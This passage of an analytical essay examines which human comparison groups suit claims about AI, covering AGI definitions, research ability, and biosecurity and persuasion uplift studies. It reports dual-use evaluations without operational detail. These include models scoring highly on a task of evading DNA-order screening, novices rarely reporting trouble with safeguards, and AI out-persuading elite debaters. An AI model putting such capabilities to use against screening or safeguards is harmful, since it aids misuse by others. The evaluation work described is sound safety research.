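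If the top fifth of performers in a field earn 80% of its income, and incomes follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for such markets, then the top fraction *q* of performers earns about *q*<sup>0.14</sup> of the income. The bottom half would earn only about 9%, and the top 1% would earn 53%. A system better than 99% of performers would therefore outperform people who together earn less than half of the income.

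Research can work in a similar way. Tadepalli criticises a standard economic model in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In work where individual contributions do add up, such as labelling images, many mediocre workers can replace a good one, so the typical worker is the right comparison.

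Both exceptions change the reference group but keep the argument's main idea, which is to compare the system with whatever the buyer would otherwise choose, which may be a top performer or nobody at all.

### Economic definitions of advanced AI

Definitions of advanced AI often refer to economic work, but few specify clearly which workers the system must beat. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more precise standard, requiring AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional.

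| Source | Whom AI must match or beat | At what work | Forecast for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey quoted by Grace and colleagues | A typical human | Most professions | not given |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Human workers | Every task | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Human workers | Every occupation | 2138 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
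| OpenAI's charter | Humans | Most economically valuable work | none |

All else equal, a stronger reference group means a later forecast date. Yet the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, whose standard was the 90th-percentile professional, gave an earlier date than the respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, who considered unspecified "human workers". The surveys differ too much in other ways to isolate the effect of the reference group. They had different respondents and took place ten years apart, and the newer definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical.

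The 2050 date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%, and the unconditional date for a 50% chance is later than 2050.

Even within the survey by Grace and colleagues, forecasts depended heavily on the question wording and the respondents. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast by 77 years. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform workers at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. Answers also varied with whether respondents gave the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. These differences are far larger than the shift of up to two and a half years from replacing contractors with maintainers.

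The choice of occupation moved the dates even further. The median respondent expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years and AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. A definition that covers every occupation therefore depends on the one hardest to automate, and the percentile required in the others may hardly matter. To isolate the effect of the reference group, a survey would have to ask half its respondents about the median professional and half about the 90th-percentile professional, and keep everything else the same.

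OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people only at "most" work, so the system need not do so in the hardest occupation. But "most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most of the money. In GDPval's full set, half of the tasks are worth no more than $147 and three-quarters no more than $354, but a few are worth thousands, which raises the average to $391. A system that outperformed people on only the cheapest three-quarters of the tasks would therefore cover at most 41% of the set's total value. It would meet the definition if "most" refers to the number of tasks, but not if it refers to their value.

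## Which group fits scientific claims about intelligence and research

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system could do, but many researchers use the term to make a claim about intelligence itself, namely that a system has a human ability such as reasoning, memory or general intelligence. Other scientific claims are about research, for example that a system can prove new theorems. Most people can reason but have never made a scientific discovery, so the two kinds of claim need different reference groups.

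A claim that a system has an ability only requires the system to match the weakest people who clearly have that ability. For example, someone who wobbles along on a bicycle can ride a bicycle, even though most cyclists ride better. Percentiles instead measure how good the system is. The best-known scientific definitions of AGI mix having an ability with being good at it, and they set a higher standard.

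### Skilled adults and well-educated adults

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by their performance and by their generality, meaning the range of tasks they can do. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six levels of performance:

| Level | Whom the system must match or beat |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Nobody |
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled human |
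| 2. Competent | The 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | The 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | The 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Every human |

As the performance levels rise, the reference group changes from unskilled people to skilled adults and then to everyone. If "skilled" means having the skill being tested, the group also changes from task to task. Suppose 80% of adults can write a clear letter and 5% can read music, and that everyone who lacks a skill scores below everyone who has it. A Competent system would then outscore 60% of all adults at writing letters and 97.5% at reading music.

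Comparing an AI with skilled adults makes sense for a single skill, because outscoring people who can't read music shows very little. But people don't meet that standard for general intelligence. A woman who has a tenth of the skills on a long list, and is better than the median skilled adult at half of those, is Competent at 5% of the list. She is unskilled at most of the other tasks, so the scale would rate her general intelligence as Emerging.

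*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who criticise Morris and colleagues for treating every system as either narrow or general and propose five levels of generality instead. Levels would also describe people better, since everyone has some skills and lacks others.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use one kind of person throughout. For them, AGI is an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This sounds like a higher standard of schooling than the upper secondary education that Burnell and colleagues require. The definition covers ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points signify AGI:

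| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total means that it earned 57% of the points available for things that well-educated adults can often do, not that it outscored 57% of those adults. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores describe the state of AI in 2025.

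A total score can also hide how unlike a person a system is. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, which few people would, but a person with its score for storing long-term memories would have severe amnesia. No well-educated adult resembles GPT-5, which scores 57% overall, and none would be much like a system that scored 80% overall but still scored zero for memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what individual well-educated people can do, not their combined knowledge. They call their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and leave out specialist knowledge that matters mainly for jobs. Their sample questions make this distinction hard to apply. One asks for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, another for the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and a third for a discussion of contrapposto (a pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Many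 well-educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. Unless the assessor allows many wrong answers, an AI needs something close to the combined knowledge that the definition is meant to exclude to get full marks in general knowledge.

### One claim under six kinds of definition

The verdict can change even when the comparison person stays the same. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of a common argument, not a quotation from anyone. Aguilera Briones judged it under five families of definitions and one position that rejects a single definition:

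| What the definition counts | Example | How precisely the example states the standard of comparison | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Low | Can pass |
| Replacing human workers | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Undecided |
| Position on a scale of levels | *Levels of AGI* | Partial | Fails |
| A full profile of human abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | High | Fails |
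| Efficiency at learning new skills | François Chollet's definition, which the ARC puzzles test | High | Fails |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible | The view that any definition of intelligence depends on values | Not applicable | None |

The evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. *Levels of AGI* placed leading language models at the "Emerging" level, and the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a second, harder set of ARC puzzles. The claim was undecided under the economic definition because nobody had shown that AI could replace workers across most of the economy.

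The claim and *A Definition of AGI* both compare AI systems with a well-educated adult, but the claim fails under the paper's definition. The claim requires a system to beat this person on many tasks, while the definition requires it to match the person on every ability. Anyone claiming general intelligence for a system therefore has to specify the reference group, which tasks count, and whether strength in one task can make up for weakness in another.

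Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that independent raters might reach different results. The one pass is also close to automatic, because almost any system that is good at something will meet a definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks. Some of the failures could change with new evidence, since AI systems now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, though these are easier than the set behind the 24% figure.

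Such differences can matter outside science. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Under those terms, the choice between "many tasks" and "every ability" in defining AGI could have decided when valuable rights expired. In April 2026, according to Aguilera Briones, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

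### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a Comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist from the University of California San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means strong performance across many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning.
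2. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them can do every cognitive task.
3. We recognise it in people from their behaviour, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models perform strongly across many domains.
5. Language models therefore have general intelligence, insofar as individual people do.

The comparison is with one person, who need not be an expert. In Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen points out that no person knows everything or solves every problem. That rules out a composite champion who is best in every field at once. It also fits the earlier point about cyclists, because people who would fail every question in a mathematics olympiad still have general intelligence.

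Chen and colleagues then give evidence of abilities far beyond this person's. The lowest of their three tiers requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think leading models have reached the expert tier. If ordinary people are the standard, the argument needs less depth than these results show.

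Breadth is the harder part of human intelligence for an AI to match. Someone who fails a mathematics olympiad can usually learn a new job and remember next week what happened today. Choosing an ordinary person as the standard makes the mathematics easier to match, but an AI would still need these other abilities.

Chen and colleagues deal with missing abilities largely one at a time. For example, they answer the objection that language models have no bodies by arguing that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compares the models' memory problems to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and argues that people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent.

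Comparing any one of a system's deficits with the same deficit in an intelligent person is reasonable. Together, though, these comparisons create a composite patient with one person's paralysis, another's amnesia and a third's blindness, and we may have no example of a person with all these deficits who is clearly intelligent. That makes the standard too lenient, whereas the composite champion sets one that nobody meets. A fairer test is whether any one person could lack everything the system lacks and still count as generally intelligent.

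Daniel Story, another commenter, finds a related problem in the definition. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later say that requiring abilities that involve a body is a human-centred bias. Story replies that their own definition already uses humans as the standard, so a disembodied alien could be intelligent without meeting it.

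### Whether behaviour is enough

Most replies accept an individual person as the standard but dispute what good performance shows. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Comment's argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Anyone who rejects functionalism can accept every test result and still reject the Comment's conclusion.

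The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we judge another person, our evidence includes the knowledge that a human brain produced the answers. He concludes that the same behaviour can justify inferring intelligence in a human but not in a computer.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further. He argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, so their behaviour needs no further explanation in terms of intelligence. Oddly, this reasoning implies that people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of neurons. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, also disputes how much we know, saying that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models'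 abilities emerged.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, combine the objection to behavioural tests with evidence about how the models behave. In a study they cite, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but people tended to withhold judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident answers. The paper also doubts the Turing test, in which a judge decides from a text conversation whether the other party is human. Johnson reports that GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time in one test, more often than real people did. A lenient judge makes parity easier to reach, as with translation, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that much weaker programs have also fooled non-expert judges.

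In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured how differently people and AI agents can work when their scores are equal. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people from the platform Prolific and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from the people's.

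Rmus and colleagues then trained a program to tell people from agents on each of these 13 tasks. The program did barely better than guessing when it used only the scores, with an average AUC of 0.55, but it reached 0.88 when it used details of how each participant worked, such as the order of clicks or how they responded to a loss. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that may benefit from such differences. The agents acted through software that turned their choices into clicks and keystrokes, so some of the differences may come from that software rather than from how the models solve problems.

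A system can have an ability even if its methods differ from people's, just as a calculator can divide. But different methods can fail on different problems. Maudlin's table of answers, for example, would be perfect until someone asked a question that was not in it. Tests of an ability should therefore use problems that neither the system nor the people have practised, as the ARC puzzles are meant to do. For such tests, a well-educated adult who has never seen this kind of puzzle is a better comparison than one who has solved hundreds.

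### Whether people do a task and whether they can

Human scores need the same caution as model scores. Performance is what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence is what they are able to do. Someone who is able to do a task can still fail it because they misread the instructions, got bored or made a slip.

The ARC study by LeGris and colleagues shows how much one condition can change the result. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether their answer was right. On the 400 harder puzzles, their results were:

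| Attempts allowed | Average success rate | Puzzles that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

A system that solved 55% of the puzzles would beat the average participant given one attempt but lose to the average participant given two. About 24% of failed first attempts were followed by a success on the second. A test with one attempt would have recorded those participants as unable to solve puzzles they could solve. The study can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having another try.

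Also, 242 of the 946 people who worked on the harder puzzles did not finish. If someone quits because a puzzle is dull, we can't tell whether they could have solved it. The average after three attempts fell to 55.9% when LeGris and colleagues counted all the missing puzzles as failures, and rose to 68.9% when they counted them as successes.

To find out how people typically do, researchers need a random sample of the population working under ordinary conditions, including those who lose interest. A convenience sample is good enough for finding out whether people can do a task, as long as participants understand the instructions, have a reason to try and get enough attempts. Researchers who claim that AI lacks an ability "humans" have should use evidence of what people can do, but must then test the AI system under equally good conditions.

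The same distinction applies to AI. In the experiment by Rmus and colleagues, many of the tasks on which agents did worse than people involved moving images, but the agents saw only separate screenshots. Rmus and colleagues attribute the failures to this limitation rather than a basic inability. A person who saw the same tasks as a series of photographs might have failed too. *Levels of AGI* likewise rates a system's potential rather than its performance in everyday use, and Aguilera Briones notes that the two can differ because it is hard to get a system to show everything it can do.

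### Contributing to research

Judging whether a system can contribute to research requires two comparisons. A result is new only if nobody in the field already had it, and how impressive it is depends on what working researchers in the field could have achieved with similar time and resources. Average adults and most students are the wrong group because they produce almost no research.

Beating researchers on a test is not enough to show that a model can do research. Small language models have been better than neuroscientists at picking out real results, and the knowledge this shows could help a laboratory choose its experiments, but people still had to think of the experiments and carry them out.

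It is fair to compare one system with everything a field knows, because researchers meet this standard all the time. A doctoral student who proves a minor theorem has found something that no mathematician had published, even though many mathematicians are ahead of her on most other points. Similarly, a new theorem from an AI system shows that the system contributed something, but not that it is better at mathematics than mathematicians.

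A case from early 2026 shows why both comparisons are necessary. Language models had produced correct proofs for several of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results were new if nobody had already published a proof. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that the proofs were correct but give two reasons to think they are less impressive than they sound.

The first objection is that the models mainly searched for and recombined existing techniques, an assessment attributed to mathematicians including Terence Tao. This is a good reply to the claim that the models invented a new kind of mathematics, but a weaker one to the claim that they did what working researchers do, because many published proofs also combine known techniques.

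Their other reason is that some Erdős problems remained open because they were obscure rather than hard. Suppose each serious attempt by a specialist has a 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that it is still open is 64% after two attempts, but only about 1% after 20. A problem's age is therefore weak evidence of its difficulty unless we know how many people have worked on it. To compare a model with mathematicians, researchers could give both the same unsolved problems and the same amount of time, and report the failures as well as the successes.

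The comparison must also account for human help. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that current models depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate answers and correct errors. If a mathematician chose the problem and rejected nine faulty proofs before accepting the tenth, the result belongs to the mathematician and the model together. The natural comparison is then with similar mathematicians working without the model. These objections apply to the proofs reported by early 2026, and later results need their own assessment.

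### Scales without people

Given how much depends on the choice of people, some researchers would rather leave them out. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a criterion-referenced scale that groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score for a family is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family:

*F* = min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>).

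A system that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three sets of reasoning tests gets 0.4, its lowest score, for reasoning. To reach a given level, a system must pass a threshold in every family and stay above it when the tests change slightly. The level that the paper labels "AGI" requires a system to keep improving itself without help across many kinds of tests. None of these conditions refers to human scores.

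Unlike a percentile, a criterion-referenced score can distinguish between systems that outscore every person. If the best person can solve 60 problems out of 100, systems that solve 65 and 95 get the same percentile but different criterion-referenced scores. Aguilera Briones allows for definitions of this kind, which could rest on an absolute threshold or a formal property, though all the examples he scores use a human standard.

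The thresholds are harder to justify without a comparison to people. A reader who learns that a system scores 0.8 in reasoning will want to know whether a child, an engineer or nobody could do the same. The term "AGI" adds to the problem because most readers will take it to mean something like human intelligence, whatever the formal condition is.

Even writers who dislike the usual terms find it hard to avoid comparing AI with humans. *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was* describes a 2026 preprint in which Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that its authors mostly avoid "human-level" because it could mean several things. They still use "superhuman", which they acknowledge assumes a human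 reference point.

A scale can define its levels without reference to people and still report how people score on it. The logarithmic scale that Romero and colleagues propose tries to build the human comparison into the scale by tying each level to a share of the world's population. A simpler method is to test a few named groups, such as adults with secondary schooling and researchers in the field, and report their scores next to the system's. The system's score then stays the same if someone later adds a group or finds a mistake in the human data.

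## Which group fits claims about dangerous capabilities

Claims about research are about what a system produces, while claims about dangerous capabilities are more often about what it lets people do. Someone who says that a language model makes biological weapons easier to build means that some people could use the model to do serious harm that they could not do before.

Such a claim needs two reference groups. One consists of the people the system would help, often novices, whose results without it show what they can already do. The other consists of the people whose scarce skill the system would supply, usually experts, whose results show how much the novices lack. The improvement in a person's performance that comes from using an AI system is known as uplift, and the two groups together give it a scale:

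share of the gap closed = (*N*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub>) / (*E* − *N*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the novices' score without the system, *N*<sub>1</sub> is their score with it, and *E* is the experts' score. If novices score 10 alone and 40 with the system, and experts score 70, the system closes half the gap.

A study that leaves out either novices or experts can mislead. If the system raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3%, the rate has tripled, but without experts for comparison, the study would not show that novices are still far behind experts who succeed 90% of the time. A study without novices cannot show whether the system helps them. The formula does not include the system's own score, so a system could outscore every expert and still close none of the gap between novices and experts.

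### Virologists tested in their own specialties

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of requests for practical help with problems in virology experiments. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how the human scores were obtained. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must identify all the true ones. Expert virologists who had not seen a question before had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.2% overall and 21.1% on the 107 questions without images. When the test was released in 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of the virologists,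 even within their own sub-areas.

An average of 22% is compatible with judging most statements correctly, because a question counts as correct only if the test-taker judges every statement in it correctly. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8<sup>7</sup>). At 90% per statement, the score more than doubles to 48%.

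The virologists were tested on their own sub-areas, so unfamiliar specialties can't explain their low scores. This makes the comparison stronger than most others with credentialed experts. It is good evidence that the model had written knowledge few virologists could match in half an hour. But a novice using the model would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work by hand.

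Suppose a procedure requires both a correct plan and skilled execution. A novice has a 10% chance of getting the plan right and a 20% chance of carrying it out, while an expert has a 90% chance of each. The novice succeeds 2% of the time and the expert 81%. A model that supplies an expert's plan raises the novice's chance of success to 18%, a ninefold increase that closes only about a fifth of the gap between novice and expert.

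### Novices with models on written tests

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered questions from several biology tests. They alternated between using only the internet and using the internet along with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Share of the gap closed |
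|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 132% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 150% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% | less than 100% |

On two of these tests, the novices with models did better than the experts. This may be partly because the novices had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question. Ten people are also too few to represent novices in general.

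Across all the tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio.

On the molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who used them. Comparing only the models' solo scores with experts' scores would therefore have overstated how well novices could do with the models.

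Safeguards could widen the gap between what a model can do and what a novice gets from it. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This doesn't establish that the safeguards failed 89.6% of the time, since a participant might meet a refusal and not mention it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on hands-on biology tasks. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests.

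Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks based on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had up to 39 sessions of four hours each, and received safety training but no scientific instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used an AI model.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference of one person is no evidence that models made novices worse, and only weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

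Other results point to a modest benefit. 68.8% of people with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Even if experts always succeeded at this task, the models would have closed 30% of the gap between people without models and experts. People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

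Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

### Why the test and the trial can both be right

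The virology test compares a model with experts, and the trial compares novices who have models with novices who don't. A model can therefore beat experts on the test while its users barely improve in the laboratory. The written study used models of the same generation, and its novices improved a great deal, so people without training can draw on the models' knowledge. Something other than access to that knowledge probably held back the novices in the laboratory.

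In the written study, novices received questions that specialists had composed, and could give them to a model almost unchanged. In the laboratory, novices had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong and what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot a bad answer or choose a useful follow-up question. The models also often recommended incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task.

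Manual skill is another obstacle because it is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two in five people with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although heavier use of models or images did not predict success in growing cells.

The trial had no group of experts, so nobody knows how much of the gap between novices and experts remained on most tasks. It also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The average novice may not be the one who matters most, because a few unusually capable people can be enough to make a claim about misuse true. Only nine participants finished the core sequence, too few to show whether models help the most capable novices more.

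### Experts who score too low

Experts' scores can be misleading too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, can do computer-based biology. Some tasks are dual-use, meaning they could serve research or harm. The study recruited biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology work and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they completed.

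| Task | Experts | Experts' mean score | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Its percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 33% | 94% | 92nd |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | 13 | 22% | 78% | 100th |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 20% | 100% | 100th |

Every model tested outscored the median expert wherever it gave enough answers to be scored. Beating all nine experts on the robot task shows only that a model outscores at least 72% of such experts, by the small-sample bound given earlier, and this assumes the nine were a random sample.

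Liu and colleagues doubt that the experts performed at their best. The benchmark treats every task as a programming problem, but a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool. Several experts made coding errors, including some in the logic of their programs. The experts spent 175 hours in total, or about five hours per submission, so some may also have run out of time.

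The choice of expert baseline can greatly change estimates of uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave the fragment task to novices who could program, and they scored 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them. If both studies scored the task in the same way, the novices' gain was 375% of their initial gap to the experts' 33%. If experts with their usual tools would have scored 90%, the true figure is 83%. The novices improve by the same amount in both cases, but they end up far better than experts in the first and somewhat worse in the second.

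People who lack time, tools or incentives produce a low baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore requires developers to report how much time the people tested had and which resources they could use. For full marks, developers must also describe how they motivated people and how long a typical question took. In an illustrative example in the standard, experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. By contrast, the *ABC-Bench* experts earned about $40 an hour if they used all their time, and their pay depended on reasonable effort rather than their scores.

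### Experts who hide a danger

A baseline can also be too high for the claim. Suppose novices score 10, ordinary specialists 50 and the world's leading specialists 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer could truthfully report that a model scoring 60 is below the best human experts, but a novice who could make full use of the model would outperform most specialists. On the molecular biology test described above, novices with models scored lower than the experts but higher than novices without models.

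The comparison should make the claim harder to establish, so the right comparison depends on what is being claimed. A developer who claims that a model is safe should show that it adds little to what novices can already do, since showing that it falls short of leading experts proves much less. A researcher who claims that a model has reached expert level should compare it with well-paid experts who have their usual tools and enough time.

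### The people named in safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite it. The thresholds name very different people, and some name nobody:

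| Threshold | Human group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices whom the model would help |
| OpenAI, High, cyberattacks | None; the standard is the kind of attack and target |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyberattacks | None; the model must act without human intervention |
| OpenAI, Critical, persuasion (version 1, since dropped) | "Almost anyone", as the person persuaded |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, AI research | A junior AI researcher whose work the system could automate |

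The wording of the two High thresholds comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI restated the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The last row comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which reports that in 2025 both companies also treated helping a malicious novice with biological or chemical weapons as a sign of high risk.

OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". This definition fits many participants in the laboratory trial, where half came from biological fields, better than it fits the people with backgrounds in English and philosophy who took the written tests. A result for either group is therefore only partial evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

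OpenAI's threshold also specifies that novices without the model have the tools available in 2021. The date matters because the tools people would otherwise use now include earlier AI models. Suppose each new model makes novices 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. No single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the success rate would be about six times as high. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a similar cumulative increase when developers compare a new model only with existing ones.

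Thresholds for automated research or attacks need only one of the two groups, or neither. If a system does all the work, nobody has to understand its answers or carry out its instructions. For automated research, junior researchers are a sensible reference group because the system would replace them. For cyberattacks without human intervention, a criterion-referenced standard is simpler because a successful break-in is just as harmful however few people could have done it.

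### Persuaders from crowdworkers to champions

Persuasion is another case in which a system can cause the effect directly. OpenAI removed it from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, arguing that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to deal with them through its terms of service instead. The blogger thezvi called the argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

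Early experiments found AI systems no more persuasive than people on average, but later ones suggested that some systems could match or beat paid crowdworkers. The later results could mean either that AI was unusually persuasive or that the crowdworkers were unskilled and had little reason to try.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger groups in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed messages to an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change after a chat with an AI system about a non-political topic.

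| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowdworkers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. Even after this coaching, the AI was clearly more persuasive.

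The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour, but they were no more persuasive than the tournament's best performers, who earned £24. As with face recognition, people selected for measured skill did as well as people with professional experience.

AI's lead over elite debaters was a little more than half its lead over random crowdworkers. Nearly half of the lead over crowdworkers therefore came from their lack of skill, preparation or incentive. Testing AI only against crowdworkers would have correctly shown that it was ahead, but would have greatly overstated its lead over people in general.

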